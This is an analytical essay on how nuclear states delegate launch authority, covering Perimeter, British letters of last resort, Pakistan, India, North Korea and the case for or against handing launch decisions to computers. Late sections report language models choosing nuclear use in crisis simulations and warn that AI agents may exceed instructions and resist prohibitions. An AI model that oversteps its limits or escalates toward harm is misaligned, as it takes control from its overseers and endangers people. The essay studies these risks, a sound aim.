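Let p be the chance that the warning is true and q the chance that retaliation would still happen if the leader waited. If he waits, the chance that the attack is real and goes unanswered is p(1 − q). Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10%. A reserve system that raised q from 50% to 95% would cut that chance from 5% to 0.5%, while launching at once would still carry a 90% chance of starting a war by mistake.

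At least one Soviet leader would probably have welcomed such an option. In a 1972 exercise, officers briefed Leonid Brezhnev on a hypothetical American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button and wanted the defence minister to confirm that this was definitely an exercise (National Security Archive, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, 2009).

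Perimeter can explain only part of any Soviet patience, because the policy of riding out an attack was more than ten years older. That policy also had modest aims. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders with such aims had little reason to fire early just to avoid losing missiles.

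Blair disputes that the Soviet Union relied on waiting at all. He writes that it followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, which he considers prone to accidents. If he is right, Perimeter did not persuade Soviet leaders to give up launch on warning. Podvig thinks that from the early 1980s Soviet leaders prepared to fire while an attack was still under way, but only after the first explosions. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, though Podvig suspects this may be partly meant to leave an attacker uncertain.

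The historical record cannot settle the question. The false alarm that Petrov reported came sixteen months before Perimeter entered service. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket from Norway, and word of it apparently reached a command centre in Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin claimed the next day that he had used his terminal to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this, and no account suggests that anyone sent the preliminary command. The leaders did wait, but they had little reason not to, because they faced a single rocket in a year without a crisis.

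A secret system can give a leader this reassurance, but it does not deter an attack on him. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter hidden from Washington anyway, repeating the mistake that Ellsberg saw in American secrecy. Belyakov's proposal to notify the adversary would have avoided this mistake, but it was part of a plan for a more dangerous system.

### Whether it added a path to mistaken launch

Perimeter could also have started a war by mistake, but only if four things happened together: the leaders had activated it, the sensors registered nuclear explosions, the links to the General Staff failed, and the officers decided to fire. In principle, this was a stricter test than the rule that let the American commander in the Atlantic treat silence as evidence of an attack. An earthquake could shake the ground and a broken cable could cut the links, but neither would produce a nuclear flash.

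But one accidental nuclear explosion on Moscow could have met two of these conditions at once, the same problem that Furtherance had with Washington. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have presumed that a single detonation was accidental and chosen not to retaliate. If the explosion had killed them, officers who knew much less would have had to make that choice. Blair was right that the risk rises in a crisis, when the leaders are most likely to have activated the system.

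It is hard to judge whether the officers would have caught such a mistake. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one, at division level, obeyed, and the others recognised the error. This is encouraging, but those officers were judging an alert order in peacetime, whereas the officers in Perimeter's bunker would have faced a launch decision in a crisis, with nobody left to call.

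The duty officers would also have depended on the same sensors as the machine. Podvig asks whether it matters if an officer turns the key after seeing a red light or the signal behind the light turns it directly. It matters very little if the officer has orders to fire whenever the light comes on. But an officer with some discretion might notice that there had been only one explosion, when a real American attack would have caused hundreds. An automatic circuit would prevent a launch in that case only if its designers had anticipated it.

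Podvig reports, from an interview with the Soviet weapons expert Gennady Khromov, that Perimeter's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This was a design target, not a measured result. It also did not cover the single explosion on Moscow, because officers who misjudged the explosion and launched would have been acting with authority.

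Perimeter was probably safer than launch on warning if Soviet leaders used it instead of launching early. A false radar signal alone could not have triggered it, because it also required nuclear explosions. If the leaders kept launch on warning as well, Perimeter did less to reduce the risk of launching on a false warning, and it added a second way to start a war by mistake.

Podvig is more concerned about automation earlier in the sequence, when officers assess the warning and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. Computers already do part of the assessment. If they also took over the decision to activate, or if leaders simply approved whatever the warning system reported, a false alarm could switch Perimeter on without anyone seriously considering whether the attack was real.

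## How other nuclear states divide authority

The other nuclear states faced the same dilemma with smaller arsenals and much less money, and their answers differ widely. A British submarine captain goes to sea with working missiles and a sealed letter from the prime minister. For years, India kept its warheads disassembled, with the parts held by separate civilian agencies. Feaver and Arceneaux have each tried to explain why some governments hand over usable weapons to their militaries in peacetime and others wait until late in a war.

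### What makes a state delegate

Feaver examined this question in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992). Reliable data on the newer nuclear states were scarce, so he reasoned from general principles. He argued that two pressures matter most.

He called the first factor "time-urgency", meaning how quickly a state believes it must be able to fire. A country with few weapons, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy next door could lose its whole arsenal in one strike, so it has good reason to let crews fire at short notice. The second is trust between civilians and soldiers. A government that trusts its officers can give them the weapons, while one that fears a coup will want to keep the weapons itself because a rival would gain so much by seizing them.

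India and Pakistan do not fit the second idea, that leaders delegate more readily when their military has not threatened civilian rule. India's leaders keep very tight control even though the armed forces have never challenged them. Pakistan plans to release its weapons early in a crisis, although its army has taken power four times. Time-urgency does not explain India's choice either, since India borders two nuclear-armed rivals and still prefers to wait.

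Feaver's argument about trust assumes that civilians decide who gets the weapons. In Pakistan the army largely decides for itself, so the Pakistani case is weaker evidence against his argument than it seems. India is stronger evidence against it, because Indian civilians do decide and have strong reasons to trust their soldiers.

Arceneaux began questioning Feaver's framework as a doctoral student, in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (2015). He developed an alternative in his dissertation, *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), and tested it in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, partly through interviews with Indian and Pakistani officials and retired officers. He asks three questions about a state, in a fixed order.

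How a state divides launch authority may depend first on whether it has a nearby enemy with decisively stronger conventional forces that could invade by land. A state in that position can't stop an invasion with its own conventional forces, so it threatens to use nuclear weapons early. The threat is more believable if commanders near the front can carry it out.

He then asks whether the regime faces serious threats at home, such as a coup, an armed rebellion or mass protests. If it does, its leaders will want to keep the weapons away from domestic rivals. A regime that fears both invasion and overthrow compromises with conditional control, under which it keeps the weapons to itself only until a crisis begins.

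Arceneaux considers how far the armed forces run their own affairs only if both answers are no. Military organisations generally like to control their own equipment and plan their own operations, so they will push for custody of the weapons where they have the influence. He judges this autonomy by non-nuclear matters, such as who appoints senior commanders and who decides on troop deployments, because judging it by control of the weapons would make the explanation circular.

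| Stronger enemy nearby? | Serious threats at home? | Military autonomy | Predicted handover of usable weapons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not considered | In peacetime | France in the Cold War |
| Yes | Yes | Not considered | Early in a crisis | Pakistan |
| No | Yes | Not considered | Late in a crisis | South Africa under apartheid |
| No | No | High | In peacetime | Britain |
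| No | No | Low | Late in a crisis | India |

Arceneaux counts nine of ten cases as fitting his theory, or eight of nine if he excludes North Korea because so little is known about it. That is a good score, but the test is weaker than it sounds because the theory has five possible paths, with about two cases for each, and he knew most of the outcomes when he designed it.

Some of the results also depend on judgment calls. Arceneaux decides that India has no conventionally superior enemy nearby because mountains now protect its border with China, which defeated it in 1962. If he had counted China, he would have wrongly predicted that India hands over its weapons in peacetime. The British case also required a judgment. Many Cold War analysts thought Soviet conventional forces outnumbered NATO's by ten to one or more, but Arceneaux argues that the English Channel and the allied armies on the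 continent kept Britain safe from a rapid defeat. He would have predicted peacetime delegation either way, though by different reasoning, so the British case is a weaker test of his theory.

His first question helps explain why an American general in Germany during the Eisenhower years could answer a conventional assault with nuclear weapons. The theory covers only the smaller nuclear powers, but the American army in Germany was in much the same position as a weak state with a strong neighbour.

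Like Narang, Arceneaux explains when soldiers get the ability to fire, and he has much less to say about permission.

### Britain's letters of last resort

British officers shaped the country's nuclear command from the beginning. In 1948 the government asked the chiefs of staff how to bring nuclear weapons into the forces, and they referred the question to a committee made up entirely of senior officers. It recommended that the Royal Air Force (RAF) keep all the weapons' components. From 1954 the RAF could get its nuclear bombers ready and into the air before the government gave its approval. The bombers would then attack or fly to a holding area and wait for instructions.

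Britain's military chiefs became uneasy about how a launch order would reach them, and in the early 1960s they asked for a review. The review confirmed that only the prime minister could authorise nuclear use, but it also made sure that the forces could still fire if the political command failed.

Submarines became Britain's main nuclear deterrent in 1969. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", and every missile submarine carries a copy in a safe. It tells the captain what to do if he can't communicate with the country's political leaders. The crew has everything it needs to launch, and the missiles have no coded lock.

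Arceneaux reports that the United States tried to share its lock technology with Britain, which turned it down. The Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that such locks are "not relevant" on a submarine because so many people have to act together to launch. The US Navy made the same argument until Washington overruled it.

Britain plainly favours "always" in the capability it gives submarine captains. Whether it also favours "always" in authority depends on the prime minister's letters, whose contents are secret. A letter could order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the captain. Only the last would be full predelegation, because the captain would decide. An instruction to retaliate would be an order given in advance, though the captain would still have to judge whether its condition had been met. If the letter forbade retaliation, the captain would be able to launch but would not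 be authorised to.

The arrangement avoids two mistakes that the Americans made. Because each prime minister writes a new letter, no captain carries instructions that an earlier leader wrote for a different enemy, as American commanders did under Furtherance. Britain also keeps the letters' contents secret but not their existence, so an enemy can't count on safety after destroying London and can't plan around the instructions. President Johnson's denial in 1964 gave up part of that advantage.

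The captain still has to decide that the government is gone. Like the American commander in the Atlantic, he has to tell a destroyed capital from a broken radio link, but he has to do it underwater. Lewis and Tertrais observe that parliamentary systems tend to make nuclear decisions collectively, even where the prime minister could legally act alone. The British system departs from that practice when the government is destroyed, because it then relies on one person's letter and the judgment of the officers who open it.

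### Pakistan's short-range missiles

Pakistan officially keeps its weapons under central control. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which makes nuclear policy and oversees the forces. The Strategic Plans Division, a military body, runs the arsenal day to day. Arceneaux concludes that military commanders hold the real power over nuclear use.

Pakistan's controls are fairly strict in peacetime. It keeps the nuclear cores separate from the detonators and the warheads separate from the missiles, and two or three people must take part in every step. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who headed the Strategic Plans Division from 2000 to 2013, said the weapons have locks with twelve-character codes. After the scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad, Pakistan also began screening everyone in the programme every two years, with checks on their finances, political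 ties and mental health.

War with India would severely strain this system. India spends more than five times as much on its forces as Pakistan does, and several of Pakistan's main cities and roads lie close to the border. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the Strategic Plans Division, told Arceneaux that Indian forces could break through within one or two weeks.

Indian planners have also looked for ways to fight without triggering a nuclear response. Under an idea called Cold Start, India would answer a terrorist attack by quickly seizing a small piece of Pakistani territory and using it to bargain. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile for the battlefield. Kidwai said in 2015 that some in India saw room for a conventional war despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and that the Nasr was meant to close that gap "at the lowest rung".

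A weapon like this is hard to keep under central control. To stop an armoured advance, it has to be near the fighting, where the enemy may overrun it or cut its communications. The missile could be lost while its crew waits for a code from headquarters, but if the crew is given the code in advance, a frightened or isolated officer could start a nuclear war over a few miles of ground.

There is some evidence that Pakistan would let go of the weapons early. Mahmud Durrani, later the national security adviser, suggested in 2004 that military bases hold the authorisation codes and that junior officers could put them together on the orders of their unit commanders. Khan wrote in 2003 that the military custodians must be "technically self-sufficient" and able to launch even if no orders reach them. Analysts believe that the parts of a weapon are no more than ten kilometres apart, and may be at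 a single site. They also think that technical teams on the bases can bypass the locks. (Even a good lock only buys time, as Narang points out.)

This evidence is limited because Durrani and Khan wrote years before Pakistan deployed the Nasr, and both described what the forces can do. Neither account shows that a field commander has written permission to fire. Arceneaux cautiously infers that a commander who had lost contact "appears capable" of authorising a launch. Although the Nasr's organisation and purpose are well documented, there is little documentation of when launch authority would pass to commanders at the front.

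Pakistan has a reason to leave this vague. It wants the world to believe its weapons are safe, which calls for firm central control, but it also wants Indian generals to worry that an invasion would put nuclear weapons in the hands of officers with little time to think. Conditional control lets Pakistan claim "never" in peacetime and threaten "always" in war. The risk comes in the days between peace and war, when crews would be assembling and moving weapons while Indian intelligence watched.

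### India's separated arsenal

India has favoured "never" more consistently than any of the other three. Until at least the mid-2000s, the civilian atomic energy department kept the nuclear cores, a defence research agency kept the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces had only the aircraft and missiles. Nobody could use a weapon until these organisations combined their parts. Ashley Tellis, an analyst of Indian strategy, called this a "super-PAL" because keeping the parts in separate places prevented unauthorised use, as a lock on the weapon would.

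India's prime minister must approve each of four steps towards using nuclear weapons: arming them, dispersing them, attaching them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. Instead of predelegating authority, India has an alternate chain of command that passes it to a designated successor if the prime minister dies.

The system grew out of civilian wariness of the army. After independence in 1947, India's leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief so that no single officer could speak for all the forces, and for decades they resisted creating a similar post. They also kept the military at a distance from the nuclear programme. Admiral Arun Prakash, a former head of the navy, called this "a policy of segregation" and told Arceneaux that politicians feared access to nuclear weapons would give the armed forces too much power at home.

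That history complicates the idea that India has no reason to delegate. Its civilians could trust the army partly because they had carefully kept it weak. Feaver treated trust as a reason to hand over the weapons, but in India the habit of keeping the army weak made it obedient and also led civilians to keep tight control.

New technology is eroding India's physical separation of warheads from missiles. Some of its newer land-based missiles, and all of its submarine missiles, come in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached. A submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads, so the navy holds complete weapons for weeks at a time, and India must rely on codes and discipline instead of distance to prevent an unauthorized launch.

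Indian officials play down the change. Lieutenant General Balraj Nagal, who commanded the nuclear forces from 2008 to 2010, called it a "natural evolution". Arvind Gupta, a former deputy national security adviser, said civilian control was still the "guiding principle". Some scholars, including Christopher Clary and Narang, are less sure that the old practice will last. Interviews with officials suggest that coded locks exist, but the details are secret, and the officials offering reassurance helped to run the system.

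India must decide again how to divide launch authority for its submarines. If crews need a code from Delhi, an attack that killed everyone able to send it would leave the submarines unable to launch, though they are the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy. If crews don't need a code, India will have moved close to the British arrangement at sea while keeping its old rules on land. Narang expects states to mix arrangements in this way. A single label for a whole country will then become less and less useful to analysts.

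### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea has publicly gone further than the others. A law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons". It also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike, under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

The two provisions fit together, despite appearing contradictory, in the way that Feaver and Geers thought American predelegation did. Kim decides in advance, and whoever or whatever fires later carries out his decision. The law doesn't specify whether "automatically" means by a machine or by officers with standing orders and no discretion.

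The North Korean law has a looser trigger than Perimeter, which required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with Moscow. Under the law, an attack need only put the command system in danger, and a conventional air raid on a headquarters could do that. Someone would still have to judge whether the raid was aimed at the command system or at something nearby.

Little is known about how North Korea would carry out the law in practice. The ruling party's Central Military Commission is thought to manage the warheads in peacetime, and military units would collect them once Kim gave the order. There is no evidence that the weapons have coded locks. Lewis and Tertrais found that every nuclear state except North Korea claims to require two people at some point in the launch process. State media reported in 2016 that the weapons must be "on standby so as to be fired any moment",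 which would be hard if the warheads were in storage.

Arceneaux expects Kim to keep control in peacetime and delegate it early in a crisis, because he fears both an American invasion and his own generals. Some evidence supports this prediction, but the automatic strike is documented only as a declaration. It favours "always" and is easy to announce, so it may be a bluff. Even a bluff could deter, because North Korea, unlike the Soviet Union, has told its enemies what would follow an attack on its leader, and they can't safely assume that it is lying.

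### Delegation and the fear of decapitation

Arceneaux argues that giving commanders nuclear weapons early in a crisis can produce a nuclear war that nobody chose. His clearest example is a hypothetical crisis in Korea. The United States and South Korea resume large military exercises to reassure the South. Kim mistakes the exercises for the start of an invasion and has his officers fit warheads to missiles. American intelligence sees this but can't tell whether he means to attack or only to protect himself. Washington strikes the missiles rather than risk an attack, and the commanders who still have weapons fire them.

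Each step makes sense to the person taking it. Arceneaux sees a similar danger with Russia, where an enemy that merely came close to a red line in Ukraine could prompt Putin to move warheads out of storage. He is less worried about China, which has historically kept its warheads apart from its missiles until late in a conflict. An adversary would therefore have less to see and misread in a crisis.

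Keeping nuclear weapons under central control can be just as dangerous as handing them over. A leader who expects to die in the first hour of a war, and knows that his forces can't act without him, has a strong reason to fire before then, because he must either use the arsenal or lose it. His enemy may also conclude that one well-aimed strike would end the war. Arceneaux accepts much of this argument, and writes that states with vulnerable command systems face pressure to use nuclear weapons early.

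Threats against leaders make both dangers worse. In 2017 South Korea announced plans for a "decapitation unit" to frighten the leadership in Pyongyang. In 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, spoke of a "Libya model" for disarming North Korea, which brought to mind the overthrow and death of Muammar Gaddafi. A leader who hears such threats can delegate launch authority early, prepare automatic retaliation or plan to strike first, and none of these makes his enemies safer.

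It is hard to say which danger is greater, because no crisis has yet fully tested either approach. One clear disadvantage of early handover is that it concentrates the risk in the days when both sides are most frightened. Peacetime delegation on the British model spreads a smaller risk over many years and gives an enemy nothing new to see. But Britain can do this because its submarines are hard to find and its officers are unlikely to seize power, and Pakistan and North Korea cannot count on either condition.

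Outsiders have had little success in changing how other states control their weapons. According to Khan, Pakistan refused American locks because it suspected they contained a hidden means of disabling the warheads. Arceneaux therefore recommends reducing the fear that leads states to delegate early, first by dropping talk of overthrowing regimes. Pulling troops back from a frightened state's borders would be more convincing, since its leaders would have longer to negotiate before they felt they had to release the weapons, but it might also tempt them to attack a neighbour. He also favours banning battlefield nuclear weapons, because they create the strongest pressure to delegate, but the states that have them mostly expect to lose a conventional war.

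## What changes when the delegate is a machine

A government that doubts its officers would survive an attack or follow their instructions could give standing launch authority to a computer. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) study systems that, once activated, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. They see such automation as closely related to delegating authority to lower-level officers, because both reduce the leader's control over the decision to fire.

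Eisenhower's instructions set out what a commander had to establish before he could use nuclear weapons. We can judge delegating launch authority to a machine by asking how much of this a computer could establish, and whether it would do so better than a general.

### The 1959 conditions as a computer rule

Suppose an enemy attacks American forces overseas with conventional weapons. A commander could reply with nuclear weapons if there was clearly no time for a presidential decision, the attack was on a "major" force, and he had made every effort to reach the president. A programmer's first draft of these conditions might look like this:

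1. Check whether the unit under attack is on a list of major forces.
2. Check whether it has lost more than 20% of its strength within an hour.
3. Try every channel on a second list to reach the president or a successor.
4. If nobody answers, and the unit will be lost before a decision could arrive, fire at the attacking forces.

The figures are only examples, but a program needs some figure wherever the drafters wrote a word such as "major" or "clearly".

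| Condition | What sensors and clocks can supply | What someone must choose in advance | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time for a presidential decision | Missile flight times, time since the last message | How long a decision takes, and what margin counts as "clearly" | When an army is about to lose a battle |
| Attack on a major force | Explosions, reported losses | A list of units and a level of losses | Whether a small unit matters politically |
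| Evident intention to destroy the force | Nothing direct | A substitute, such as the rate of losses | What the enemy wants |
| Every effort to reach the president | The state of each link, a log of attempts | The channels to try, and how often | Whether there is another way to get an answer |
| Agreements with the host country | Nothing | An up-to-date table of agreements | What an ambiguous promise allows |

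The time condition is the easiest to convert. Let T be the number of minutes before a response becomes useless, and D the number of minutes a presidential decision would take. The program may fire only if D is greater than T. Since D is uncertain, "clearly" becomes a probability, such as a 95% chance that D exceeds T. T can be calculated from the path of an incoming missile, but for an army under attack it depends on how the battle is going, which no sensor measures.

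A computer might do better than an officer at consulting the president. It could try every line at once, keep trying without tiring, and record each attempt. But for a computer, "every effort" would mean every channel on its list, while an officer might also think of calling an embassy or switching on a civilian radio to hear whether stations in Washington were still broadcasting.

A list of major forces is quick to check, but it can become outdated. Furtherance still counted Romania as an enemy after Washington had promised to treat it differently. A program would be no better or worse than a paper order in this respect, because both would preserve the old definition.

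The enemy's intention is the hardest condition to program. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and national security, argues that AI is less risky where people can check its output against a clear correct answer, and that it is poorly suited to judging intent (Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). The programmer would have to substitute something measurable, such as the rate of losses. A local clash or an exploding ammunition depot could then meet a condition that the drafters had written to exclude small incidents.

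Programmers could instead make the computer estimate the probability of an attack and fire if it exceeds a threshold. On 5 October 1960, a new early-warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar was picking up echoes from the moon rising over Norway, and the station corrected the error before NORAD had informed the president. The 99.9% could reflect only the explanations that the system's designers had allowed for, which evidently did not include the moon. The political scientist Nathan Orlando retells the incident in "Salvific User Error", a 2026 article in *Survival*, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI.

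A rule with several conditions has a similar weakness. Suppose that a real attack comes once in a thousand years and a false warning comes once a year. About one warning in a thousand is then real. Now suppose the rule also requires a loss of contact with Washington and a nuclear flash on a separate sensor, and that each of these accompanies only one false warning in a thousand. If the two are independent, a false warning meets all three conditions once in a million years, so 99.9% of the warnings that satisfy the rule are real.

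That figure no longer holds if a single fault can produce all three signals. The chance that the attack is real falls to about 91% if such a fault occurs once in ten thousand years, and to about 9% if it occurs once a century. A program can apply any threshold exactly, but nobody has seen enough of these faults to know how common they are. A general does not know the rate either, but he can take account of a fact that nobody included in the rule.

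Lin applies this point to November 1979, when a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on American warning displays. He thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains the data a real attack would produce. That depends on where the AI gets its data. Officers resolved the alarm by checking the satellites and radars directly, and a program with the same connections could have done so too, but only if its designers had anticipated that kind of fault.

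Delegating to a machine also changes what the president grants. Eisenhower gave his commanders permission to fire, so a commander could still decide to wait even if every condition was met. A program fires when its conditions are met, so its rule is an order given in advance, like a British prime minister's letter that tells a submarine captain to retaliate. Designers could add reasons for holding back, but they would have to specify those in advance too.

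With machine learning, nobody has to write explicit rules, because the system finds patterns in examples. However, Lin explains that the system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally can't turn back into rules they understand. A president who delegated launch authority to such a system could not read the conditions he was approving. Horowitz and colleagues write that engineers can read older, rule-based systems, but that these often perform poorly in new situations.

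A learning system also needs examples, but no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. The examples would have to come from exercises and simulations, which reflect what their designers expect. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a Soviet precedent, a computer program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing fears. Schwartz and Horowitz say this bias contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

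### Where each delegate does better

| | Senior officer | Computer system | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the conditions | Can use facts nobody listed, but may stretch the wording | Applies the same test every time, even a bad one | Machine in familiar situations, officer in new ones |
| Refusing or delaying | Can wait on a vague doubt | Waits only for reasons its design allows for | Officer |
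| Errors across several delegates | Partly shared | Almost identical across copies | Officer, if launch requires agreement |
| Deception | False reports and forged orders | The same, plus hacking and corrupted data | Probably the officer |
| Speed | Minutes | Fractions of a second | Machine |
| Returning authority to the president | Must be convinced that the caller is the president | Can stop at once on a valid code | Machine, if the code is secure |
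| Accountability | One named person | Spread among leaders, designers and operators | Officer |

A program has no policy of its own like the one LeMay claimed to have, does not fear for its troops, and cannot stage a coup. Horowitz and colleagues note that a regime afraid of its own officers might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Automation is an improvement for a government that worries mainly about disloyal commanders.

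Engineers can test a program far more thoroughly than anyone can test a general. They could run it through millions of simulated attacks, whereas the clean record of the American commanders covers at most 119 commander-years and includes no attack. But the simulations would contain only the faults and attacks that someone had thought of. A set written in 1960 would probably have left out the rising moon, which set off a false missile warning at the Thule radar station that year.

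Early results from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are discouraging. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that when researchers at King's College London had such models play out international crises, the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. Another study, which Orlando quotes, found that most models escalated even in neutral scenarios but rarely chose nuclear weapons. The gap suggests that results depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. Neither study tested a system built to control weapons, and a rate of nuclear use means little unless we know what people would do in the same game.

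The officer's main advantage over a machine is that he can refuse. Orlando argues that human doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that people have prevented disaster by departing from their instructions. His chief example is Petrov, whose role he probably overstates. But departing from instructions can also be dangerous. In 1962, Soviet generals shot down an American U-2 over Cuba without permission, which a program with the same orders would not have done.

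Whether to prefer people or copies of one program depends on how many delegates must agree. In the earlier example, a false warning reached seven headquarters, each of which could launch alone and had a 10% chance of accepting the warning. The chance of a mistaken launch was 52%. Seven copies of one program with the same data would all give the same answer, so if the program also had a 10% chance of accepting the warning, the chance of a mistaken launch would be 10%.

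The comparison reverses if the government requires agreement. If four of seven independent officers must agree, the chance of a mistaken launch drops to about 0.3%. For the copies it stays at 10%, even if all seven must agree. Real officers fall between these cases, because they share training and watch the same screens. A government could order several different programs, but they would still share some errors if they used the same sensors and were trained on the same simulated wars.

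Copies also make deception more rewarding, since a method that works against one works against all. Horowitz and colleagues describe two methods. An attacker can feed a neural network data designed to make it misidentify something with high confidence, or tamper with the examples it learns from. The first weakness had no known solution when they wrote in 2019.

An enemy might well try to hack or deceive the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which officers, officials and academics from several countries faced a crisis. Many players who had a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. People can be deceived too, but an enemy may need a different lie for each of seven generals.

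Returning authority to the president should be easier with a machine. A commander would have to decide whether an unfamiliar voice belonged to the lawful successor, while a program could stop as soon as it received the right code. But an enemy who stole the code could also use it to stop the retaliation.

Accountability is harder to assess. Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, insist that "accountable humans" must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Punishing the person responsible might be impossible after a nuclear war. Accountability probably matters more beforehand, because an officer who expects to answer for an order has a reason to check it.

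A machine would in principle give elected leaders more control, since no officer would make policy during an attack. But engineers would choose many of the thresholds, and few presidents could tell whether the code matched what they had approved. If Blair is right that the Minuteman locks were set to zeros, a secretary of defense could not tell whether even a simple combination had been set as he intended.

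### Whether AI agents keep to their limits

A program that applies the 1959 conditions would do only one thing. A government might instead give launch authority to an AI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent could look for explanations that nobody had listed, as an officer would, but it would also have more freedom than the program to exceed its instructions.

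Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, considers it highly likely that armed forces will eventually adopt AI agents for operations and intelligence analysis. He warns that agents can take initiative without direct human involvement and learn over time, which makes their behaviour hard to predict or control. Horowitz and colleagues had similarly warned in 2019 that, under some conditions, AI systems learn in unexpected ways that may not match what their users or designers intended.

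Shanahan also expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them towards a task. Much of a nuclear predelegation consists of prohibitions, such as the ban on striking the Soviet Union in response to an attack on forces overseas. That counts against giving an agent launch authority and relying on written limits to restrain it.

A narrow program on isolated computers, with physical locks between it and the weapons, would be easier to confine. But it would again depend on a fixed rule, with its lists and thresholds.

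### Cyber operations as an intermediate case

Governments already face a milder version of this choice in defending computer networks. Feaver and Geers compared nuclear and cyber predelegation in 2017 and found three similarities, each a reason to give authority to specialists in advance: attacks are fast, they often surprise the defender, and few political leaders understand the technology.

The speed of an attack could push a government beyond predelegation to automation. Feaver and Geers expect that commanders in a nuclear war would, in most scenarios, have enough warning to think about their response, so the delay to avoid was that of consulting national leaders. A cyber attack may do its damage before a commander can collect evidence. In that case, advance permission would not help, and the defence would have to be automatic.

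Predelegation mainly addressed the loss of contact with the president, and an officer who has lost contact can still act within minutes. This weakens the case for delegating to a machine, whose greatest advantage over an officer is that it can act in less than a second. Speed would matter most in defence against incoming weapons, but even there it brings risk. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, although human operators were involved.

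Antivirus companies were collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, so nobody could list every possible cyberattack in advance. Feaver and Geers concluded that predelegated authority for cyber operations might have to be broader than for nuclear weapons and reach further down the chain of command.

They nevertheless wanted to keep it mainly defensive, for two reasons. The first is that attributing a cyber attack is difficult. A ballistic missile has a "return address", but the trail of a cyber attack often ends at a hijacked computer. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on both classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not say precisely which one. The Pentagon still responded by banning flash drives throughout its forces, because the code had entered through one.

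The second reason is impact. The effects of a cyber attack are often temporary, and Feaver and Geers did not think they threatened the country's survival, so political leaders had less reason to accept the risks of delegating authority. Feaver and Geers also pointed out that although electronic signals travel fast, a serious cyber operation usually takes many steps at human speed, which gives defenders several chances to stop it.

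Feaver and Geers discuss responses to a cyberattack that range from mild to severe. A defender can discard malicious traffic before it arrives without knowing who sent it. A more forceful response would stop only the harmful process on the attacking computer. The most severe would shut that computer down, even though it might also support a hospital or a power supply in another country. Feaver and Geers would require firm attribution before any significant retaliation.

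Automation is easiest to justify for the mildest of these cyber actions, because that action stays on the defender's own network and people can undo it. Nuclear retaliation strikes another country, is irreversible, and requires knowing who attacked. Nuclear air defence was closer to the cyber case because the target was in front of the weapon and there was little time to act, but a nuclear explosion over Chicago would have been irreversible.

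Feaver and Geers thought it would be hard to limit predelegated cyber authority to defence. Nuclear predelegation began with air defence and spread to retaliation within a few years, and they thought cyber authority was even more likely to spread because cyber weapons are less destructive. A government that introduced an automatic nuclear system only to intercept missiles could likewise extend it to retaliation.

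### An American "dead hand" and its critics

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks*, an online security journal, that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave much less time to react, and a first strike could disable the American command system before anyone ordered retaliation. An automatic system would ensure retaliation and so discourage the attack.

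Orlando opposes automatic launch but accepts much of this diagnosis. According to RTVI, he says an attack with the most advanced weapons could leave as little as three minutes for a decision. He also sees the appeal of a system that would still carry out its strikes if part of the command network failed.

Lin writes that "no serious proposal has emerged" for entrusting a computer with the decision to launch. That is hard to reconcile with Lowther and McGiffin's article, unless he does not regard it as serious. Theirs is a minority view, since Schwartz and Horowitz find that very few scholars favour automating nuclear use.

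The main difficulty with the proposal is deciding when the system should fire. If it fires on warning, a false alarm could still set it off, and the president, who might have doubted the alarm, would no longer be involved. If it waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, the three-minute limit no longer matters much. American submarines would probably still be at sea hours later, so an officer with standing authority would have time to find out what had happened.

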